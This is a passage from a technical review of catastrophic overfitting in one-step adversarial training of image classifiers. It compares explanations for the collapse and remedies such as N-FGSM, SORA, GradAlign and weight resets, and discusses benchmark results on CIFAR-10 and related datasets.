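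One hypothesis is that a collapse lets the network use features that are easy to learn but easy to perturb. A network that relies on these features classifies clean images well, but an attacker can disguise or erase them. Robust training should therefore push the network towards features that are harder to learn. If one-step training instead makes its own attack ineffective, the network can keep using the easy features. The increase in clean accuracy during a collapse fits this hypothesis.

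Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues induced the collapse by changing the images, which is the best evidence that its cause can lie in the data. Their experiment shows that easily learned, non-robust features can trigger a collapse, but not that they cause every collapse on unmodified photographs, where such features are hard to isolate.

Zhao and colleagues compare the collapse to a backdoor. A backdoored network behaves normally until an input contains a trigger, a pattern that an attacker planted in the training data. They suggest that FGSM perturbations in a collapsed network contain a similar pattern for each class, which the network uses to identify the correct label. This resembles label leaking, in which the perturbation reveals the label used to compute it.

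To test this, they kept a running average of the perturbation signs for each class and penalised individual perturbations for being close to it. At a budget of 16/255 on CIFAR-10, one-step training with a random start ended with 0.00% accuracy under 50-step PGD. With the penalty, final accuracy was 21.00% under PGD and 14.76% under AutoAttack. The penalty also prevented collapse on CIFAR-100 and with a second architecture.

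But preventing a collapse doesn't prove why it occurs, since a penalty can also change the loss in other ways. This penalty's effect is also not entirely clear. The derivative of the sign function is zero almost everywhere, so a penalty on the signs provides almost no gradient for training unless the implementation uses a substitute.

Two other findings by Zhao and colleagues fit poorly with the trigger explanation. The perturbation signs for different classes formed separate groups before the collapse but overlapped completely afterwards. If the perturbations contained a pattern that identifies the class, they should still differ between classes. Zhao and colleagues instead interpret the overlap as a sign that the network processes perturbations through a separate pathway. They also found that perturbations within a class were more alike during PGD training than during FGSM training, yet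 PGD training did not collapse.

They could also reverse the collapse for a time. One epoch of training on clean images was enough to make the network suitable for one-step training again, but the collapse tended to return when one-step training resumed.

The thesis *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Lin, 2025) attributes the collapse to "pseudo-robust shortcuts", which let the network resist the training attack without becoming robust. Lin found that suitably perturbing the weights during training could disrupt these shortcuts. This fits both the trigger hypothesis and the easy-feature hypothesis, so it does little to decide between them.

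The explanations are partly compatible. Easy features could lead training toward a distorted loss, and abnormal examples could then make the distortion worse. The order of events and the four-filter experiment support local non-linearity as the immediate cause of FGSM's failure. Researchers agree less about why training produces that non-linearity in a deep network.

### Why weak tests miss the collapse

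A collapsed network exhibits gradient masking, which even several PGD steps may not reveal. Pan attacked a collapsed network with three PGD steps of 2/255 and measured 86% accuracy, but ten steps broke the same network. A developer who monitored training with the three-step attack would have thought robustness was improving when the network had just lost it.

Pan suggests that such a network has very large logit margins, so its loss is nearly flat around an image and short attacks make little progress. But PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so small gradients don't shorten its steps unless they round to zero. It is more likely that these attacks fail because the loss gradient points in a misleading direction.

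Measured accuracy can decline gradually as the attack gets stronger. Zhao and colleagues tested a collapsed ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 16/255. The model had been trained with a one-step attack that started from accumulated earlier perturbations instead of random noise.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 82.37% |
| FGSM | 71.19% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 13.13% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 8.09% |
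| PGD, 50 steps | 3.12% |
| AutoAttack | 0.00% |

A ten-step attack shows that this network has a serious flaw but still makes it look somewhat robust, even though AutoAttack finds an adversarial example for every test image.

Sometimes ten-step PGD doesn't reveal the problem. Pan's one-step method includes a safeguard that resets the weights when robustness drops. In a run with unlimited resets, one collapsed checkpoint had 43.2% accuracy under ten-step PGD on the validation images but only 7.5% under AutoAttack. The cosine between the directions of the training attack and PGD was 0.055, so comparing the directions would have exposed the failure.

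Another collapsed run also passed that check. Its cosine was 0.854 and its validation accuracy under ten-step PGD was 59.2%, but its test accuracy was 25.6% under 50-step PGD and 7.6% under AutoAttack. Pan attributes this to memorisation of the validation distribution. That explanation is surprising because the validation images were held out from training, and the validation and test attacks also used different numbers of steps. Neither the cosine nor a short PGD attack on a validation set can replace a strong attack on separate test images.

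Higher accuracy under attack than on clean images is a clear warning sign. The attacker may leave an image unchanged, so the strongest attack can never raise accuracy. One of Zhao and colleagues' collapsed networks on CIFAR-100 had 39.40% accuracy on clean images and 47.41% under FGSM. The FGSM perturbations helped the network classify the images, while PGD reduced its accuracy to 0.00%.

The length of an iterated attack's perturbation can also reveal a collapse. The Frank–Wolfe attack builds its perturbation as a weighted average of corners of the ball. When successive gradients point to very different corners, the corners partly cancel and the perturbation's Euclidean length is small. In *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training*, this length dropped during the collapse. Two steps were enough to detect the drop, even though the two-step attack fooled the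 network on only 16% of the images.

### Robust overfitting is slower

PGD training has a different problem with a similar name, robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy slowly declines on the test images while it continues to rise on the training images. Wei and colleagues trained a variant of ResNet-18 with PGD for 200 epochs and found that it was most robust at epoch 108. In their experiments at 8/255, robust accuracy on the test images fell from 47.8% to 42.5%, a typical decline that leaves the network with most of its robustness.

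In catastrophic overfitting, the model fails to generalise from the training attack to stronger ones, and it can lose all robustness within an epoch. This differs from robust overfitting, where the model fails to generalise from the training images to new ones.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion added a penalty for poor gradient alignment to FGSM training and saw no collapse, even in runs of up to 200 epochs. But robustness on the test images still declined slightly when they trained for more than 30 epochs, so preventing catastrophic overfitting does not prevent robust overfitting.

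The two failures may still have something in common. Lin argues that networks memorise particular training patterns too strongly in both cases, and Wei and colleagues found a loss of shared features in both. The distinction still matters in practice, because stopping PGD training late lowers robust accuracy by a few points, whereas stopping one-step training late can reduce it to zero.

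## How can one-step training be kept close to PGD training?

Researchers have tried to prevent catastrophic overfitting by changing the perturbation that the single step produces, by adding a penalty to the loss, and by restoring earlier weights once robustness starts to fall. The amount of computation a remedy adds matters as much as its effect. One-step training takes two gradient passes per image and ten-step PGD training takes eleven, so tripling the computation of one-step training would lose nearly half of the saving.

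### Why a random start helps

A random start was the first remedy to work on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but researchers disagree about why. Wong and colleagues say it works because the noise makes the training examples more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reject this explanation because PGD training worked just as well when every perturbation was moved to a corner. They think a random start helps because it shortens the perturbation.

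Their formula for the length comes from looking at one coordinate. Suppose its gradient is positive. The starting value is uniform between −ε and ε, the step adds α, and clipping cuts the result off at ε. The average square of the result is

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta_i^2] = \frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\left(\int_{\alpha-\varepsilon}^{\varepsilon} u^2\,du + \alpha\varepsilon^2\right) = \frac{\varepsilon^2}{3} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} - \frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon},$$

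and a negative gradient gives the same value. (This treats the sign of the gradient as independent of the noise in that one coordinate, which should be nearly true when there are thousands of coordinates.) Over $d$ coordinates,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} - \frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}}.$$

With the step of 1.25ε that Wong and colleagues recommend, the root-mean-square change per coordinate is 0.89ε. At a budget of 8/255, that is about 7/255, compared with 8/255 under FGSM. The squared length of the perturbation is 21% smaller, and for a quadratic loss the error of the linear approximation shrinks in proportion. With a step of 2ε, the root-mean-square change is exactly ε, so the random start doesn't shorten the perturbation. Training at this step size collapsed despite the random start.

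If only the perturbation's length matters, plain FGSM with a smaller step should do as well as FGSM with a random start. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this on CIFAR-10, using early stopping to select the network before any collapse. Averaged over five runs, accuracy under PGD at 8/255 was 36.35% after training with a step of 8/255, 45.35% with a step of 7/255, and 45.60% with a random start. Randomness therefore added almost nothing over the smaller step.

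But these figures were measured with early stopping, so they show how robust a network becomes before a collapse, not whether it collapses. Without early stopping, plain FGSM training avoided collapse only up to a budget of 6/255, while training with a random start avoided it up to 9/255. At 9/255 the formula gives a typical change of 8/255 per coordinate, and plain FGSM training collapses with changes of that size. The noise must therefore do something besides shortening the perturbation.

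A later method points the same way. In 2022, de Jorge and colleagues proposed N-FGSM, which draws the noise from a wider range than the ball and, as Teymourian and colleagues describe it, drops the clipping:

$$\delta = \eta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x+\eta, y)\big), \qquad \eta_i \text{ uniform on } [-k\varepsilon,\, k\varepsilon], \quad k > 1.$$

The average squared coordinate of N-FGSM's perturbation is $\alpha^2 + k^2\varepsilon^2/3$. With $k = 2$ and $\alpha = \varepsilon$, the perturbation is about 1.5 times as long as FGSM's. Length alone does not determine how soon training fails, since N-FGSM was the more robust method in *FastAT Benchmark*'s comparison. Its accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 was 47.77%, compared with 43.09% for an ordinary random start and 37.28% for plain FGSM. N-FGSM needs no extra gradient pass.

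Variety may still matter, though not quite for the reason Wong and colleagues gave. In Teymourian and colleagues' study, the collapsed network resisted some step sizes along the FGSM direction and failed at others. Noise may counter this pattern by spreading out the points that the attack reaches. The experiment with corners can't rule this out, because its ten-step attack can find a harmful corner even when the FGSM corner is harmless.

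Noise seems less useful for attacks with more steps. In two-step PGD training with steps of ε/2, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that a random start lowered accuracy from 48.43% to 45.06%. Doubling the step size raised it to 48.07%, still no better than starting from the image itself.

### Choosing the step from the curvature

A developer can adjust the step size during training instead of fixing it in advance. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2022) based it on the size of each image's gradient. According to Teymourian and colleagues, a 2025 method by Zhao, Ding and colleagues sets it for each image based on how similar the starting noise is to the gradient direction. That similarity affects the length of the final perturbation, because a step in the same direction as the noise adds to it, while a step in the opposite direction partly cancels it.

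SORA, the method of Teymourian and colleagues, derives the step from a quadratic model of the loss. Let $g$ be the input gradient at the starting point, $p = \mathrm{sign}(g)$ the FGSM direction and $H$ the Hessian. Along $p$,

$$L(x + \alpha p) \approx L(x) + \alpha\|g\|_1 + \tfrac12\alpha^2\, p^\top H p.$$

If $p^\top H p$ is negative, the loss rises, peaks at $\alpha = \|g\|_1 / (-p^\top H p)$ and falls again. Computing the Hessian would take far too long, but a second gradient $g'$, measured after a trial step $\alpha_0$, gives the same information, because $p^\top g' \approx \|g\|_1 + \alpha_0\, p^\top H p$. Substituting this into the formula for the peak gives

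$$\alpha^* = \frac{\alpha_0}{1 - v}, \qquad v = \frac{p^\top g'}{\|g\|_1}.$$

The number $v$ is the slope at the end of the trial step divided by the slope at its beginning. If the slope has halved, $v$ is 0.5 and the peak lies at twice the trial step. If the slope has turned negative, the trial step passed the peak and $\alpha^*$ is smaller than $\alpha_0$. If $v$ is 1 or more, the loss is still rising at least as steeply as before, and SORA uses its maximum step of 2ε.

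The second gradient takes almost no extra computation, because the weight update already produces it. But it is available only after the attack on that batch is over, so SORA keeps a moving average of $v$ and applies the resulting step to the next batch, which contains different images. Teymourian and colleagues justify this by pointing out that the weights change little between batches and that a collapse affects all images. SORA also starts from random noise and draws each coordinate's step at random between 0 and $\alpha^*$.

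The same two gradients give a warning signal, which Teymourian and colleagues call PertAlign. It is the cosine between $g$ and $g'$. For a small step α along $p$, the change in the gradient is about $\alpha Hp$, and only the part of $Hp$ perpendicular to $g$ turns the gradient, so

$$1 - \mathrm{PertAlign} \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\frac{\|(Hp)_{\perp g}\|_2^2}{\|g\|_2^2}.$$

PertAlign measures how much the gradient changes direction and doesn't set the step. The quantity $v$ measures how much the slope along the attack changes. If the loss curved only along its own gradient, $v$ would fall but PertAlign would stay at 1.

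On CIFAR-10, SORA used its maximum step almost throughout training, so its rule for adapting the step had little effect. This left a one-step attack with a lot of random variation. Its perturbations are also about 29% longer than FGSM's, because its steps are spread evenly up to 2ε and it doesn't clip them to the ball.

The rule mattered more on PathMNIST, the set of medical images, where the step kept changing. SORA reached 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack on that dataset, while N-FGSM reached 1.90%. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, SORA reached 18.56% and N-FGSM 15.52%. Teymourian and colleagues kept each method's settings fixed across datasets. When they tried tuning the rival methods for PathMNIST, they found either no settings that performed well or settings that considerably lowered performance on other datasets.

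They then removed parts of SORA and trained again on PathMNIST. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45.56% to 17.23% without the adaptive step, but only to 45.35% without the random choice of step for each coordinate. The small second drop is weak support for their emphasis on variety, at least on that dataset, though the random start still supplied some. The 45.56% is also well above the 35.54% under AutoAttack, so the accuracies in this comparison are probably too high.

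### Penalising a gradient that turns

A change to the loss can attack the problem more directly, by penalising any change in the gradient within the ball. Comparing FGSM with PGD at every training step would defeat the purpose, since it means running PGD. Andriushchenko and Flammarion use gradient alignment instead, which needs only one extra gradient, at a random point η of the ball. Their penalty, GradAlign, gives the objective

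$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L(x + \delta_F) + \lambda\big(1 - \cos(\nabla_x L(x),\, \nabla_x L(x+\eta))\big)\Big],$$

where $\delta_F$ is the FGSM perturbation and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Computing the penalty takes only two input gradients per image, but reducing it requires differentiating those gradients with respect to the weights. This double backpropagation makes training about three times as slow as FGSM training.

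The table gives accuracy under PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts, averaged over five runs without early stopping.

| Training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | SVHN, 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.02% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.58% | 28.88% | 24.04% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 48.43% | 9.92% | 14.30% |
| PGD, 2 steps, with GradAlign | 47.76% | 29.80% | 31.26% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 50.04% | 33.24% | 38.32% |

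At 8/255, two-step PGD training is a better choice than GradAlign. It takes three gradient passes per image, about half the computation GradAlign needs, and produces a slightly more robust network. GradAlign is worth the extra computation at larger perturbation budgets, where two-step training becomes unreliable. It prevented a collapse on CIFAR-10 even at 32/255, although clean accuracy there was only 23%. The SVHN figure of 24.04% is only 5.54 points above the 18.50% that a classifier gets by always predicting the most common digit.

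Under AutoAttack, the CIFAR-10 network trained with GradAlign at 8/255 kept 44.54% accuracy, compared with 42.80% for the one trained with a random start. Both lost about as much accuracy as genuinely robust networks usually do, so the penalty doesn't seem to work by masking gradients. Some runs still collapsed when the penalty's strength λ was too small. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used 0.2 at 8/255 and 2 at 16/255, but they picked these values using the test images, which may inflate the results slightly.

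### Penalising curvature

Huang and colleagues penalise the change in the gradient along the attack itself. They add their curvature measure $R$, the length of the difference between the gradients at the image and at the FGSM point, to the training loss:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[L(x + \varepsilon p) + \lambda R\big].$$

$R$ is a finite-difference estimate of the second derivative in the FGSM direction $p$, without the constant denominator. Unlike GradAlign, this penalty depends on the size of the gradient as well as its direction.

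Huang and colleagues report that 50 epochs of training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 took 106 minutes with the penalty and 214 minutes with 20-step PGD, which needs 21 gradient passes per image. If running time is proportional to the number of passes, seven-step PGD training would take only about 80 minutes, less than training with the penalty. They count two more forward and backward passes for the penalty than for FGSM training alone, which should have made it about five times as fast as 20-step PGD training. It was only about twice as fast, probably because of double backpropagation.

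In their tests, models trained with the method were about as robust as PGD-trained models on MNIST and more robust on CIFAR-10. The white-box attacks included 20-step PGD and two attacks that search for the smallest successful perturbation, but not AutoAttack, so the claim that the method beats PGD training needs a stronger test.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion added a nearly identical penalty, with the norm squared, to their own FGSM training. It prevented the collapse at both budgets they tried. At 8/255 it was almost as good as GradAlign, with 47.25% accuracy under PGD, but at 16/255 it reached 25.38% compared with GradAlign's 28.88%. They attribute the gap to the fact that GradAlign does not depend on the size of the gradient. The choice of comparison point seems to matter less, because GradAlign gave similar results when they replaced the random point with the FGSM point.

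Penalizing only the size of the gradient was less reliable. It reached 46.69% at 8/255, but at 16/255 it averaged 13.64% with a standard deviation of 11 points, so some runs probably collapsed.

### Returning to earlier weights

The simplest remedy is to stop training when accuracy under PGD drops. Wong and colleagues did this by measuring that accuracy on a small batch of training images. With early stopping, plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 reached 38.86% robust accuracy instead of ending at zero. But the network had trained for only part of the schedule, and its clean accuracy was 71.14%, compared with 82.46% for their PGD-trained network.

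Pan proposes going back a short way and continuing. After every batch, training updates a running average of the weights,

$$\bar w \leftarrow 0.9995\,\bar w + 0.0005\,w,$$

which covers roughly the last 2,000 batches, or five epochs. After every epoch, the current network faces ten-step PGD on 1,000 validation images. If its accuracy is more than 8 points below the best so far, training replaces the current weights $w$ with the average $\bar w$. There must be at least three epochs between resets, and a run may use no more than five.

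The threshold of 8 points comes from Pan's runs. In 600 epochs of healthy training, accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best, but in the first bad epoch of every collapse it dropped at least 9.6 points. One run finished with 50.61% accuracy under AutoAttack with a threshold of 8 points, but only 7.94% with a threshold of 10, because the reset came one epoch later, when the collapse had already affected the average.

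The reset itself adds no gradient passes to training, because the benchmark's protocol already includes the validation attack. But Pan doesn't apply it to ordinary one-step training. The underlying method trains on clean images and penalises the difference between the clean logits $z_c$ and the logits $z_a$ of the perturbed images:

$$\mathrm{CE}(z_c, y) + \frac{\gamma}{B}\,\|Z_c - Z_a\|_* + m\,\|z_c - z_a\|_2^2.$$

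Here CE is the cross-entropy loss, and $Z_c$ and $Z_a$ contain the logits for a batch of $B$ images. The nuclear norm $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. The method needs a third forward pass in each training step.

On CIFAR-10, two of four runs collapsed without the reset, and none of four collapsed with it. Average accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.45%. Only one of the four protected runs triggered a reset, so the direct evidence that resets work during normal use comes from one run. Pan acknowledges that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 53%.

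On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, average accuracy was 27.15%. No run triggered a reset, so this result comes from the penalties alone. They needed retuning because the value of γ that worked on CIFAR-10 gave 11.20% on CIFAR-100. Pan found the new values in small sweeps and reports the outcomes as test accuracies under AutoAttack, so the search may have slightly inflated the final figure.

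Several control experiments suggest that a run recovers because its weights are reset to their average. A reset at a fixed epoch, without measuring robustness, rescued the same run almost as well (49.99%). Continuously pulling the weights towards their average was less reliable. A weak pull failed in one of five runs, and a pull 2.5 times as strong ruined training.

Resetting the network to its averaged weights doesn't rescue plain FGSM training. Pan's explanation is that the weights keep drifting and the average drifts with them. Final accuracy with resets was 38.34%, hardly better than the 37.28% from keeping the best checkpoint. Without a limit on resets, one such run triggered 68 in 100 epochs. In the benchmark's eleven CIFAR-10 runs where the current weights collapsed, the averaged weights lasted at least six epochs longer, and in seven of those runs they never collapsed. On CIFAR-100,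 the averaged weights eventually collapsed in all nine such runs. Averaging can therefore preserve a robust network for a while, but returning to the average helps only if further training doesn't repeat the damage.

### Cost and accuracy under one protocol

Accuracies from different papers are hard to compare, because a longer schedule or a better learning rate can matter more than the method. *FastAT Benchmark* trains 21 methods on the same architectures with the same 100-epoch schedule, and repeats each run three times. It keeps the checkpoint that does best against ten-step PGD on validation images. Pan's method follows the same protocol. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 and training time on CIFAR-10.

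| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% | 33 |
| FGSM, random start | 43.09% | 21.42% | 32 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 24.86% | 32 |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% | 94 |
| LIET | 49.99% | 26.64% | 43 |
| Pan's penalties with reset | 50.45% | 27.15% | 63 |
| PGD, final weights | 44.33% | 21.44% | 116 |
| PGD, averaged weights | 50.49% | 26.90% | 117 |

LIET, a one-step method from 2025, removes label information during training, which is a natural response to label leaking.

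*FastAT Benchmark* averages the weights for the one-step methods, so the fair comparison is with the last row, PGD training with averaged weights. Averaging raised the accuracy of PGD training by six points on CIFAR-10, more than most of the differences between one-step methods. The one-step methods tested on CIFAR-10 come within half a point of PGD training with averaged weights but don't surpass it, though *FastAT Benchmark* concludes that good one-step methods can match or surpass PGD training.

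Even so, half a point is a small loss for a method that takes 43 minutes instead of 117. Pan is the first author of the benchmark, of LIET and of the reset method, so the evidence would be stronger if it came from more research groups.

N-FGSM is a better choice than GradAlign here because it reaches similar accuracy in much less time. On CIFAR-10, their accuracies differ by less than the variation between runs, and GradAlign takes nearly three times as long. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and larger images, GradAlign reached 17.87% robust accuracy in ten hours, while PGD training reached 19.77% in just under eight. N-FGSM reached 18.79% in a little over two hours.

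Some individual runs also fail in ways the averages don't show. With a random start, the standard deviation on CIFAR-10 was 5.33 points. ELLE, another penalty that encourages local linearity, takes about half as long as GradAlign, but it averaged 32.46% with a standard deviation of 25.27 points. One run near 3% and two near 47% would produce those numbers. A developer who trains a single network with such a method would need to test the network thoroughly before using it.

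The benchmark has no results for two-step PGD training and doesn't specify how many steps its PGD training uses. The running time, about 3.5 times that of FGSM training, fits six or seven steps better than ten. The closest comparison of two and ten steps is therefore still Andriushchenko and Flammarion's, in which two-step training left robust accuracy 1.6 points lower at 8/255 but needed 3 gradient passes instead of 11. Those accuracies come from PGD attacks, so they can't be compared with the AutoAttack figures above.

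### Does similarity itself make a network robust?

GradAlign makes FGSM and PGD attacks more similar, and the resulting network is robust. The similarity itself could make the network robust, or it could only keep FGSM strong enough to train against.

Similarity between the one-step and PGD perturbations isn't enough to make a model robust in general. Both attacks find the same perturbation for a linear classifier, but the classifier is still easy to fool if its slope is steep. GradAlign doesn't depend on the size of the gradient, so it doesn't limit how steeply the loss rises. That limit has to come from training on the perturbed images.

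Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that GradAlign gave no benefit where one-step training doesn't collapse without it. On ImageNet at 2/255, accuracy under PGD was 41.4% with the penalty and 42.1% without it, and at 4/255 it was 30.5% with and 30.6% without. For two-step PGD training on CIFAR-10, the penalty lowered accuracy slightly at 8/255 but raised it by about 20 points at 16/255, where two-step training often fails. Making the penalty stronger than necessary slowly reduced robustness, which suggests that more similarity doesn't in itself give more protection.

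In one apparent exception, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, FGSM training with GradAlign beat training with a random start by 2.5 points, although neither collapsed. A stronger training attack could explain the difference, because the random start shortens the training perturbations, while GradAlign lets FGSM use its full step without a collapse.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained with a curvature penalty and no adversarial images, and obtained 36.3% accuracy under 20-step PGD. But their penalty also shrinks when the gradient gets smaller, so it can reduce the slope of the loss as well as its curvature. The result doesn't separate the effect of making one-step and PGD attacks more similar from the effect of a gentler slope. Training on clean images with GradAlign as the only addition would separate these effects better.

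Preventing collapse doesn't make one-step training as robust as multi-step training. On SVHN at 8/255, FGSM training with GradAlign reached 42.08% accuracy under PGD. Two-step PGD training reached 47.28% and ten-step PGD training reached 52.08%, and none of the three methods collapsed.
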